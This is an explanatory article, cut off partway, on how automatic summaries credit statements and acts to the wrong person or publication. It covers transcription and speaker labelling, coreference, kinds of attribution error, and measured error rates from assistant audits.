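# Misattribution of people and sources in automatic summaries, and how the errors spread

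## How a name gets into an automatic summary

An automatic summary is a shorter text that a model writes from a longer source text, such as an article, a transcript, a recording or a set of web pages. People often see these summaries without asking for them. Search engines place a written answer above the list of links. Phones condense a news story or a string of messages into a one-line alert. Meeting software sends participants notes and a list of tasks, and video and podcast platforms add descriptions to other people's uploads. Many of these summaries name someone, and people who read only the summary cannot check whether it names the right person.

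An *entity* is a particular person, organisation, place or work named in a text. An *attribution* links a statement, act or characteristic to the entity credited or blamed for it. A *misattribution* in a summary is a link to the wrong entity, whether or not that entity appears in the source text.

In an invented example, a little-known official, Ruiz, proposes a budget cut at a town council meeting, and the well-known mayor, Holt, opposes it. A model summarises the transcript in one sentence: "Holt proposed the cut, and Ruiz opposed it." The summary swaps who did what, but both people were at the meeting and both acts took place there, so nothing in the sentence looks odd to someone who was absent.

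A summary is *faithful* if the source text supports it and *factual* if it is true of the world. The sentence about Holt is neither. If the clerk had swapped the two names in the transcript, a summary that repeated the swap would be faithful but not factual, and one that corrected it from other knowledge would be the reverse. Usage varies in the research literature. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) call a summary "factually consistent" when readers can derive all its statements from the source, which is what "faithful" means here.

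### Copied sentences and new ones

*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) distinguishes extractive summaries, which contain exact subsets of the source text, from abstractive summaries, which contain new words and phrases. Most older systems were extractive. They scored the sentences of a document and joined the best ones. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) recounts how large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can write abstractive summaries without special training for the task.

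Copying a sentence protects the names in it to some extent, because "Ruiz proposed the cut" cannot turn into "Holt proposed the cut". *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) describes how a misattribution can still arise. Suppose the minutes of a meeting read: "Ruiz proposed the cut. Holt then took the floor. She said the library would not survive it." If a system copies only the first and third sentences, "she" appears to refer to Ruiz, who now seems to attack her own proposal.

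An abstractive model composes each sentence anew, so it can join any name to any verb. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that the leading summarisers of that time most often got entity names, numbers and pronouns wrong, and less often made errors of negation or common sense.

How a source becomes a summary depends on the product. Meeting notes begin with audio, a search answer begins with a search for web pages, and a news alert may begin with a finished article. Some products use a separate model for each step. Others use one model for several steps at once, which makes it harder to trace where a wrong name entered.

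### From sound to a transcript with names

Names are difficult for a speech recogniser, which turns audio into words, because many are rare and can seldom be guessed from the rest of the sentence. A listener who misses the end of "I second the motion from" cannot work out the surname. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026), one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words in a standard collection of recorded reading, but 32.9% of very rare words of all kinds, not only names. Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025), in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*, found that error rates were still high for names in particular, and warned that a misheard name can affect every later use of the transcript. For example, if the recogniser transcribes "Ruiz" as "Reese", the summariser receives the wrong surname for a council member.

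The newest measurements show a milder problem. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven live transcription systems in October and November 2026. The systems transcribed 81% to 95% of the words in names correctly, compared with 88% to 97% of other words, depending on the system and its settings. All the English dictation came from one person reading scripts, and it contained only 183 name words. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only Deepgram Nova-3 still had a clear gap between names and other words, and no system had one in the quiet recordings. Names are also such a small share of speech that Deepgram's gap of nearly ten percentage points added only about 0.2 points to its overall error rate, so a low overall rate is little assurance that the names are right.

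A transcript of a meeting or interview also has to record who is speaking. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. Each participant first records a few seconds of speech. The software then cuts the live audio into segments, computes a list of numbers that characterises the voice in each one, compares it with the participants' samples, and labels the segment with the closest match.

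The cuts often fall in the wrong place. In one real meeting, four turns by three people came out as a single segment under one person's label. Across sixteen test meetings, a live system built from Google's speech recogniser and a standard voice-matching model put about 22% of speaking time under the wrong speaker. Splitting the mixed segments reduced that to about 17%. Live labelling is harder than labelling a finished recording because the system cannot wait for later audio. In the council example, one badly cut segment could hold both Ruiz's motion and Holt's reply, and a summariser that followed the label would credit both to the same woman. Even when the transcripts were correct, He and colleagues saw GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, make subtle mistakes in summarising them.

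Without voice samples, software can group the segments that sound alike, but it can't name the speaker unless someone in the room says the name. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) at Otter.ai, a meeting-notes company, measured how much this matters. They generated artificial meetings for which they knew every participant and every task, and ran two sets of models on 238 of them. GPT-5.5 wrote the notes in the OpenAI set, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote them in the Google set.

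| What the models received | Tasks under the right name, OpenAI set | Tasks under the right name, Google set |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| Audio and the models' own notes from earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| All of that, plus name lists, voice samples, emails and slides | 69.0% | 63.0% |

Within each column, earlier notes hardly helped, presumably because they contained the same gaps, while outside information about the participants helped a great deal. Even with that information, roughly a third of the tasks lacked the right name. The columns do not show which company's models are better, because Porada and colleagues gave the OpenAI set credit for partly correct names but required an exact match from the Google set.

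Some of the errors made from audio alone were invented names. Darren's task was assigned to "Ryan", a name that nobody at the meeting had. Devon Ashby became "Bevan" in the notes of one meeting and "Devin" in the notes of another two days later. A reader of both sets of notes would count two colleagues who don't exist.

Transcription errors do not always spoil a summary. In *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise short office meetings from transcripts with error rates of about 11% to about 70%, which included words attributed to the wrong speaker. Automated quality scores for the summaries barely differed. This suggests that a summary can capture the gist of a meeting despite a poor transcript, but it is weaker evidence about names, because the transcripts identified speakers by number and the researchers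 matched those numbers to the true speakers as well as they could before the summarising began.

The scores may also have been insensitive to who said what. Cornell and colleagues deliberately damaged some transcripts and reported clear drops in score for two versions with half the words deleted, but not for a version that kept every word and reassigned the speakers at random. Porada and colleagues scored names separately and instructed the model that judged faithfulness to ignore speaker attribution.

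### Finding pages for a search answer

To produce a search answer, the search engine usually finds pages that match the question and gives the model passages from them. The result is what *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) calls a query-focused summary of multiple documents. To write one, the model has to select material across sources and resolve conflicts between them.

Suppose someone asks who proposed the cut. The council's minutes show that Ruiz did, but if a dozen news stories about Holt rank above them, Ruiz's name may never reach the model. The search may also bring up a page about a different Ruiz. A passage may start just after the sentence that introduced the speaker, so the quotation has no name attached. Or a newspaper may have already confused the two women, in which case a faithful answer repeats its mistake. Publications can be miscredited too. If one outlet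 rewrites another's interview and only the rewrite comes up, the answer is likely to credit the wrong outlet.

### Working out who "she" is

People rarely repeat a full name at every mention. Later in the council transcript, a speaker may say "her proposal", "the deputy treasurer" or "my colleague". Linguists call these expressions anaphors and the earlier mention the antecedent; connecting the two is called resolution. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) defines a "coreference error" as a reference in a summary that is incorrect or has no clear antecedent. Holt and Ruiz are both women, so "her proposal" could grammatically refer to either, and only the course of the debate shows which one the speaker means. If the speaker means Ruiz but the model writes "Holt's proposal", the summary has no pronoun to alert the reader to a possible mistake.

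Distance seems to make it harder for a model to work out what a phrase refers to. In *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models stories in which a phrase referred back to an antecedent about six or fifteen sentences earlier. For four of the five, the phrase was hardest to predict when the antecedent was far back and the story's title had not made it the topic. A late reference to an official who spoke once, early in a long meeting about the mayor's budget, is a roughly similar case. However, the models were small by 2026 standards, and a phrase that is hard to predict does not necessarily lead to a mistake. Two of the five models answered almost all the questions about the antecedents correctly.

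Work on older summarisers ties this step to misattribution more directly. *Coreference-Aware Dialogue Summarization* (2021) gives an example in which a chat summary mixed up which of two friends, Payton and Max, was looking for places to buy clothes and which loved reading, the same kind of swap as the one between Holt and Ruiz. When the researchers gave their model information about which expressions referred to the same person, such errors fell by 36% to 45%, depending on the method, so faulty resolution probably caused a good part of them.

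### Choosing what to keep

A summary leaves out most of its source, so it can include only some of the names. Nan and colleagues call an entity "summary-worthy" if it appears in the reference summary, the model answer that accompanies a document in a training collection. Ruiz may not meet that standard, because a phone alert has room for perhaps a dozen words and an editor might also lead with the mayor.

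A summary that leaves out Ruiz, such as "Holt opposes budget cut", is incomplete but still faithful. Misattribution becomes a risk when a summary merges several sentences into one, because if it drops the person who did something, it can credit the act to someone it still names. For example, "The council heard a proposal for a cut" and "Holt spoke about the cut" can be shortened to "Holt's proposed cut", which attributes to the mayor a policy she opposed.

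### Writing the name, token by token

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, often the most probable. In the notation of Nan and colleagues, the probability of the token at position *t* is

*p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the source text and *y*₁ to *y*ₜ₋₁ are the summary's tokens so far. Nothing in the formula requires a name to come from *x*. The model has no separate slot for "person who proposed the cut" into which it copies an entry from the transcript. "Holt" and "Ruiz" are simply two candidates with different probabilities.

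Part of each candidate name's probability comes from what the model learned in training. A name's *prior* is the probability the model gives it before taking account of the source text. If the model were given only the words "The budget cut came from", without the transcript, it would still rate some names as more likely than others. A mayor who appears in thousands of articles may well have a higher prior than an official who appears in none. If the cut came from the official, the transcript has to outweigh that difference for the summary to name the right person.

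Training can also teach a model to supply names that the source lacks. Developers train the model to give a higher probability to each token in the reference summaries, including any names that are missing from the source. Nan and colleagues checked the references in XSum, a collection of news articles, and found that only about 79% of the names in them matched anything in the source text. XSum often uses an article's first sentence as the reference and the rest as the source, so a name that appears only in the first sentence is missing from the text the model has to summarise. BART, a summariser from 2019, generated a summary saying that people in Italy and the Netherlands drank less coffee than people in the UK, although the source never mentioned the UK.

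Nan and colleagues then removed the faulty examples and trained BART again. The share of names in its summaries that matched the source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%. This is good evidence that the training data had caused much of the problem in that model. Their check would not have caught the council error, because Holt and Ruiz both appear in the transcript. They said that wrong relations between names that do appear in the source are much harder to identify, and left them to later work.

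The formula also explains the second half of the council sentence. Each new token depends on the tokens already written as well as on the source. Once the model has written "Holt proposed the cut, and", the most likely continuation is that the other person took the other side, so it adds "Ruiz opposed it". The second half fits the first, but one wrong name at the start has produced two attributions that the transcript contradicts.

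## Kinds of attribution error

Suppose a local paper, the *Gazette*, prints this account of the council meeting by its reporter Dana Webb:

> Deputy treasurer Ana Ruiz proposed cutting the library budget. Mayor Holt accused Ruiz of hiding the true figures. "The library will close by spring," Holt said.

A summary of this account can get an attribution wrong in at least eight ways. Each sentence in the table contains one of them.

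| Kind of error | Faulty summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name absent from the source | "Colin Marsh proposed cutting the library budget." | The *Gazette* mentions nobody called Marsh. |
| Swap between two names in the source | "Holt proposed cutting the library budget." | Holt gets the credit for Ruiz's act. |
| Reversed roles | "Ruiz accused Holt of hiding the true figures." | Accuser and accused have changed places. |
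| Swapped speaker | "'The library will close by spring,' Ruiz said." | The words are accurate, but Holt said them. |
| Namesake merging | "Ana Ruiz, a retired chess champion, proposed cutting the library budget." | The chess champion is another Ana Ruiz. |
| Wrong publication | "Holt told the *Herald* that the library would close." | The *Gazette* did the reporting. |
| Omitted attribution | "The council heard a proposal to cut the library budget." | The proposer is missing. |
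| Claim restated as fact | "The library will close by spring." | Holt's prediction now reads as a fact. |

### Wrong names

A name counts as absent from the source if it does not appear there in any form, including abbreviations, nicknames and other spellings. Researchers call an error *extrinsic* when it adds material from outside the source, such as the name Colin Marsh, and *intrinsic* when it rearranges what is already there.

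A swap is an intrinsic error in which the summary credits one entity's statement, act or attribute to another entity in the source. *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Shen, Liang and Xuan, 2023) gives an example from a news story with two death tolls for the war in Syria. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights put the number at 310,000, and the UN estimated at least 220,000. The summary attributed the 310,000 figure to the UN.

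A swap moves a name from one fact to another, whereas a role reversal puts one person in another's place within the same event. *CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Mohit asked Darlene about the test" becoming "Darlene asked Mohit about the test". The names, the verb and the topic are all still correct. The same mistake is far more serious if the event is an offence. A reporter's name appears on every story she writes about an offence, so a summary can turn "Webb reported that Ruiz hid the figures" into "Webb hid the figures".

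A swapped speaker is an error in which a summary attributes a statement to someone who didn't make it. If Holt tells the council that Ruiz hid the figures, the summary "Webb said that Ruiz hid the figures" gets the speaker wrong but correctly identifies Ruiz as the accused. In an example from *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a person tells a chatbot that a recipe sounds "very yummy", and the summary attributes that opinion to the chatbot.

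A pronoun can introduce any of these errors. In one chat from *CONFIT*, Amanda can't find Betty's number and suggests asking Larry, who once phoned Betty. In BART's summary, Amanda couldn't find the number and Larry "called her". A reader would probably take "her" to mean Amanda, even though every name in the summary is right.

### The right name and the wrong entity

Namesake merging combines facts about different entities that share a name. In the table's example, the summary attributes another woman's chess career to the deputy treasurer. Because the two women share a name, comparing the names in the summary with those in the source does not reveal the error. If the source is a single article, a careful reader could still notice that it contains nothing about chess. A search answer is harder to check. If the search engine has found one page about each woman, every statement in the answer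 is supported by a page, and the only error is treating the two women as one person.

A summary can get a statement and its speaker right but credit the wrong publication. Whether the credit is false can depend on the verb. If the *Herald* rewrote the *Gazette*'s interview with Holt, "Holt told the *Herald*" is false, while "the *Herald* reported" is true but gives the *Gazette* no credit.

### Missing attributions

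Omitting an attribution and restating a claim as fact both remove a link that the source contains. Neither is a misattribution, because neither links anything to a wrong entity. They differ in whether the summary still shows that somebody was speaking. "A speaker warned that the library would close" omits Holt's name, but it remains true if the library stays open. "The library will close by spring" restates the warning as fact, so it would be false in that case.

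Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, found a summary of a CNN interview that presented a speaker's opinion as fact. Terry Trippler, a travel expert, said he thought the airlines had forfeited their right to operate without some government intervention. The summary stated, without attributing the claim to him, that they had "forfeited the right to self-regulate".

Acts can go through the same change. In another example from Ramnath and colleagues, a chatbot says it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reports that it began to do so, although the conversation shows only that it said so. They call this *viewpoint distortion* and consider it acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in conversations such as those between a bank's customer and its agent. If the agent says "I've cancelled the payment", the customer needs to know whether the summary reports a cancellation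 or a promise. Not every researcher counts viewpoint distortion as an error. Ramnath and colleagues point out that the summaries in an earlier benchmark, DialSummEval, were written without regard to it.

### How published lists divide the errors

The categories in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* follow the structure of a sentence: a verb describes an event, the event has main participants, and details such as time and place surround it. An "entity error" is a wrong main participant or a wrong attribute of one. The definition explicitly includes participants who have changed places, so it covers swaps, reversed roles and swapped speakers. An "out of article error" is any information not in the source. Colin Marsh fits both labels because he is a wrong participant and does not appear in the article.

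Three crowd workers applied these labels to each sentence of 2,250 news summaries, all written by systems that predate today's chatbots. Entity errors were the largest category, at 36%, followed by out of article errors at 27%. Even when all three workers considered a sentence wrong, their agreement on the type of error was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 36% is therefore a rough guide to how often the summaries got names wrong, and it does not show how many of those errors were reversals.

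A missing speaker was especially easy to overlook. One invented example in FRANK starts from an article in which scientists say that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year. The summary uses "They say" without mentioning the scientists, which counts as a coreference error. When two workers marked an error of this type and the third disagreed, the third chose "no error" in about 70% of cases. The researchers think that people who have just read the article fill in the missing speaker without noticing, which someone who reads only the summary cannot do. Without "They say", the summary would present the scientists' forecast as fact. FRANK has no separate label for that, and the closest is "circumstance error", which includes a wrong degree of certainty.

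Lists of errors in conversation summaries put more emphasis on people. In *Multi-View Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Conversational Structure for Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (2020), a "wrong reference" ties someone's actions or location to the wrong speaker. The *CONFIT* list (2021) uses almost the same term for two errors: a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or to nobody, and one person's name in place of another's. A separate "object error" covers things and organisations, but only when they are the object of a verb. A wrong organisation as the subject, like the UN in the Syrian example, fits neither definition. The *CONFIT* definitions also compare a summary with the reference summary instead of the conversation, so a correct summary would count as an error if the reference summary named the wrong speaker.

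*Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) divides the same errors by grammar. A wrong name as subject or object is one type, and a wrong or unclear pronoun is another, although "Holt proposed the cut" and "she proposed the cut" may give a reader the same false belief.

*What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) lists types of error in meeting summaries, compiled from the research literature. Its "wrong references" category includes statements, opinions and actions credited to the wrong participant, and cases where the summary leaves the participant out. Wrong names appear again under "hallucination". A few months later, *What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) revised the list to reduce such overlaps. Its new "coreference" category still combined unresolved references, misattributed statements and missing mentions. The distinction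 between coreference errors and hallucinations also remained unclear. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, to look for hallucinations, it sometimes looked for coreference errors instead.

People seem able to apply the combined category consistently. Annotators in Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp's *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) reached an agreement of 0.79 on it, where 1 is again perfect. But the category covers any faulty reference to a person, so the total doesn't separate summaries that blamed the wrong colleague from those that named nobody.

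Ramnath and colleagues set out to remove overlaps between error categories. They objected, for instance, to the "contradiction" label in *TofuEval*, because a sentence with a wrong name or tense also contradicts its source. Their own list separates errors about speakers and turns, such as "speaker misattribution", from errors about what someone said within a turn, such as "wrong linking". In wrong linking, the summary incorrectly joins items from the conversation, as when "roasted beets and potato salad" becomes "roasted potato and beet salad", or confuses two other people a speaker talks about.

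They describe their categories as mutually exclusive, but a name that is absent from the source can fit either of two. One of their examples changes a mushroom recipe to a tofu recipe, and another adds a side of greens. The conversation mentions neither tofu nor greens, yet the tofu counts as "changed meaning" and the greens as "extrinsic conversation". So the label for Colin Marsh depends on whether he replaces Ruiz or joins her. The conversations they annotated were also much simpler than a council meeting, because they had only two parties, "Human" and "Assistant", and a misattributed remark could go only to the other one.

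Going by the written definitions, the eight kinds of error fall under these labels:

| Kind of error | FRANK | *What's Wrong?* | DIAL-SUMMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent name | Out of article or entity error | Hallucination | Changed meaning or extrinsic conversation |
| Swap | Entity error | Coreference or hallucination | Wrong linking |
| Reversed roles | Entity error | Coreference or hallucination | Speaker misattribution or wrong linking |
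| Swapped speaker | Entity error | Coreference | Speaker misattribution |
| Namesake merging | No specific label | No specific label | No specific label |
| Wrong publication | No specific label | No specific label | No specific label |
| Omitted attribution | Coreference error, if a stray pronoun remains | Coreference | Missed conversation |
| Claim restated as fact | No specific label | No specific label | Viewpoint distortion |

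The gaps for namesakes and publications are probably due to the material studied. Each summary in FRANK came from a single news article, and meetings and chats have no publisher. Both errors occur more easily in search answers. "Missed conversation" is also a poor category for omitted attribution, because it covers the loss of any detail, such as a speaker's name or a side dish.

### Correct names that the source never gives

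If speakers in a meeting transcript address Holt only as "Madam Mayor" and the summary uses her name, the attribution is correct. Whether it is also faithful to the transcript depends on how much a reader may infer from the text.

Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, asked three annotators to judge names that appeared in a summary but not in its source article. The researchers used BART to generate 77 summaries of each CNN or *Daily Mail* article and kept the one whose wording was closest to the reference summary. They then drew 50 summaries at random from those with at least one entity that matched the article word for word and at least one that did not. The annotators examined 145 entities of each kind, including quantities as well as people, places and organisations.

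Based on the published percentages, about 86 of the 145 unmatched entities did appear in the article in another form, such as a date in a different format, and about 59 were absent. The annotators could infer 29% of the absent entities from the article, as one can infer the USA from a mention of New York. They classed the other 71% as hallucinations.

An entity counted as a hallucination if accepting it required knowledge beyond the article and general understanding, even when an outside source might have confirmed it, so the 71% were not necessarily all false. Holt's name could well have been counted as a hallucination too. The sample was also small, came from a single 2019 model, and was chosen to include many unmatched entities, so it does not show how common absent names are.

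The summaries also made errors with entities that did appear in the article, using about 10% of them in the wrong context. The figure for inferable entities was 12%, but it is based on only about 17 entities.

Some professionals deliberately add names that are not in the document they are summarising. Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025), in *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, studied expert summaries of EU legislation and French legal news. Roughly two-thirds of the entities in the summaries were missing from the source documents, and the largest group of these were references to other laws. For example, the summary of one 2019 EU regulation lists a 2020 regulation that amended it. The amendment could not have appeared in the 2019 text, but a lawyer would want to know about it.

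Strictly speaking, such additions are unfaithful to the source but factual. Bendahman and colleagues call them "factual hallucinations" when a model produces them, and they trained models to produce more of them. But one of their machine-written summaries refers to Regulation 809/1273, where the document has 809/2004. A reader who checked only the source could not tell this error from a useful addition like the 2020 regulation, because the source contains neither number.

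### Mistakes already in the source

Most published definitions require only that a summary be faithful to its source. If the *Gazette* had printed Holt's remark under Ruiz's name, a summary that repeated the mistake would meet that requirement. FRANK treats the article as the truth. Ramnath and colleagues told their annotators to check only for faithfulness, even where a conversation was factually or logically wrong. Under both sets of rules, a summary that correctly attributed the remark to Holt would contain an error.

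A summary can avoid the dilemma by naming the publication. "The *Gazette* quoted Ruiz as saying that the library would close" is true even if someone else made the remark. Ramnath and colleagues want summaries to keep the speaker's point of view for much the same reason, so that a summary does not repeat a speaker's error as fact.

Whether a meeting summary is faithful depends on what counts as the source text. A summary that follows a wrong speaker label is faithful to the transcript but not to the recording. He and colleagues treat this as a fault in the transcript. They instruct the summarising model to use the speaker labels exactly as they appear, and a correction then lists the phrase, the wrong speaker and the right one. This is a sensible way to find out which step failed, but someone deciding whether to rely on the notes needs to know how they compare with the recording.

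### Speaking and acting for others

Sometimes a summary can reasonably attribute a statement or act to more than one entity. If a company's spokesperson announces that a factory will close, "the company said the factory would close" is accurate, because the spokesperson was speaking for the company. This omits her name, but few readers need it. If she adds that she is personally ashamed of the decision, crediting that remark to the company is a misattribution. "The spokesperson is closing the factory" is also a misattribution, because it presents the spokesperson as the decision-maker, much like naming a reporter as the culprit.

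Whether a summary attributes a ghostwritten speech correctly depends on the verb. If an aide writes the text and Holt delivers it, "Holt said" is correct, and a summary of what she told the council can omit the aide without error. "Holt wrote" is false. If the source reports only that she gave the speech, "Holt wrote" is also unfaithful to the source, and would be even if she had written the speech herself.

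Collective decisions are harder, because people often use a leader's name as shorthand for a government or a company. If the council approves the cut by seven votes to two and Holt votes against it, "Holt cuts library budget" is false. The headline would still be misleading if she had voted with the majority, since hers would be only one of the seven votes for the cut. It would be right if, according to the source, she had ordered the cut under her own powers.

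Replacing the council with its mayor swaps two entities in the source, but not every list of error types would include it. The "wrong reference" category in *CONFIT* requires one person's name in place of another's, and a council is not a person. The "misreferencing" category in *TofuEval* is broader and applies whenever a summary attributes a property or event from the source to the wrong entity. In its example, the summary said that a current fleet was over budget and overdue, when the source was describing the fleet meant to replace it.

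## How often summaries credit the wrong person or source

Since 2025, researchers have checked thousands of machine-written summaries and answers for errors, but they have seldom counted wrong names separately. Most of their figures cover a wider category, such as unsupported claims or poor sourcing, that also includes missing links and out-of-date facts. Such a figure can still set an upper limit on one kind of misattribution if the category includes every case of it.

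### Statements under the wrong name

The largest set of answers checked by people comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to four AI assistants, which search the web and summarise what they find. The broadcasters' journalists, 271 in all, rated 2,709 answers to these questions. They also rated 353 answers to questions of local interest, which the main percentages exclude.

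The assistants were the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. OpenAI had moved ChatGPT's free users to GPT-5 by the time the results came out in October.

The journalists checked the wording of direct quotations and the speaker's name against the sources the assistants cited. They rated a problem as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them. The rate was 20% for Gemini, about 11% for ChatGPT and Perplexity, and 4% for Copilot.

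Most of the published examples are errors in the wording of a quotation. Perplexity, for instance, quoted the head of a British trade union as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". According to the BBC article it cited, she had said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". But ChatGPT also named the wrong speaker in an answer for the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT. It credited Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the country's economy minister.

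The EBU does not report how many of the faulty answers had the wrong speaker and how many had invented or altered words. So at most 12% of answers with quotations named the wrong speaker in a seriously misleading way, and the true share could be much lower.

Ramnath and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, summarise 192 conversations between a person and a chatbot. Two annotators checked every summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The annotators found swapped speakers, turns in the wrong order, or both in 24% of the summaries, so at most 24% had a swapped speaker.

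A good part of that may come from summaries putting things in the wrong order. In many of the conversations, the person asked for something, the chatbot asked a question to narrow it down, and the person then gave more detail. The summary combined the request and the detail and put the chatbot's question after them. Each statement is still credited to the right speaker, but the chatbot appears to ask about something it has already been told.

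These two-party conversations were also an easy case. The closest figure for meetings comes from Porada and colleagues, whose best results lacked the right name for roughly one-third of tasks, but it covers who was given a task, not who said what.

### Claims that lose their speaker

A summary can also drop the speaker and present the claim as fact. Ramnath and colleagues found this in 40 of their 192 summaries (20.8%). It tended to happen in the opening sentences, because people often began by explaining why they were asking, and the explanation appeared in the summary as fact.

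Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, observed the same change in a task resembling a reporter's research. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over a US TikTok ban: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They wrote five questions, ranging from a request for the main arguments to a point-by-point request about particular court cases, and asked each one with 10, 100 and 300 documents.

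The researchers tested three tools in July and August 2025: ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about uploaded documents and cites the passages it used. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave ten answers while the others gave fifteen each. One researcher read all 40 answers sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them, or 30%. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM.

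These percentages are based on four answers from ChatGPT, six from Gemini and two from NotebookLM. (The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, which does not change the percentages.) Even if Gemini and NotebookLM were equally prone to error, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in five. Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional and warn against reading them as precise error rates.

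The kinds of error they found are more informative than the rates. The tools seldom invented names or numbers, although they made up several quotations. More often they added an unsupported description of a document, such as saying that its author had written it for a general audience, or left out who had said something. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became an unattributed statement about the dangers of TikTok. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. Someone who checked only the names in such an answer would miss these errors, because the relevant name is no longer there.

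In the EBU project, journalists judged whether each answer distinguished opinion from fact and credited opinions to whoever held them. They found a significant problem in 6% of answers, with little difference between the assistants. Copilot, for example, stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, a claim it took from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra.

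Much of the gap between the 6% and the 20.8% for conversations may come from different thresholds. The 6% excludes answers that journalists marked as having only "some issues", meaning problems too small to mislead anyone materially. Including those, 24% of the answers had a problem with opinion and fact. Ramnath and colleagues counted a summary if the error appeared at all.

The 6% and the 12% for quotations also overlap, so adding them would count some answers twice. For example, ChatGPT's mistake about Svyrydenko appears in the EBU results both as a wrong speaker and as an opinion attributed to the wrong person.

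There is some evidence of improvement. In a similar test in December 2024, BBC journalists found significant problems with opinion and fact in 12% of 362 answers, compared with 3% of 237 answers in 2025. A drop of this size is unlikely to be chance alone, but the questions had changed, and the BBC used paid versions of several assistants in the first round and free ones in the second.

Results also varied between broadcasters. Among answers with quotations, the share with a significant quotation problem ranged from 2% to 25%. The share of answers with a significant problem distinguishing opinion from fact ranged from 1% to 17%. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers in a given language, and some journalists were probably stricter than others, so these ranges do not show that assistants are many times worse in one language than in another.

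### Credit to the wrong publication

The EBU project is best known for finding that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had a significant problem with sourcing. Neither figure measures how often answers gave a wrong name, because the 45% also covers factual mistakes and missing context, and the sourcing category is much wider than its name suggests.

A companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), lists 14 ways sourcing can fail. An answer may have no sources, too many, or old and irrelevant ones. A link may lead to a page that does not exist or does not contain the claim. Only a few of the 14 involve crediting a particular organisation with reporting something it did not report. The guide puts quotations credited to the wrong speaker in its category for quotations, and misattributed views in its category for opinion.

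Gemini accounts for much of the 31% overall rate of significant sourcing problems. Journalists found such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be 18%. Gemini's rate is high partly because 42% of its answers contained no link to a specific page, which is a serious fault but not a misattribution.

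In 54% of its answers, Gemini also included an attribution to a publisher, such as "according to Radio France", that was wrong or impossible to check. The rate for each of the other assistants was 4% or less. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini introduced its explanation with "according to CBC News" and then listed five sources, none of them from CBC.

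The prompts may have encouraged this. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", to test how the assistants treated the journalists' own reporting. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction in the wording of its answers without using those sources. People who don't name a broadcaster in their questions might therefore see fewer false credits, and the 54% is a poor guide to ordinary use.

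Some answers confused two entities in the source text, crediting an opinion to the publisher instead of the people who held it. Asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini referred to "critics, including SVT", although the Swedish broadcaster had only reported what critics said. In another answer, Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without the chipmaker Nvidia, but VRT had been quoting Tom Simonts, a financial economist.

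### Claims without support in the cited pages

Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of their medical answers. In the largest and most recent of these measurements, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. About half of the searches concerned sport.

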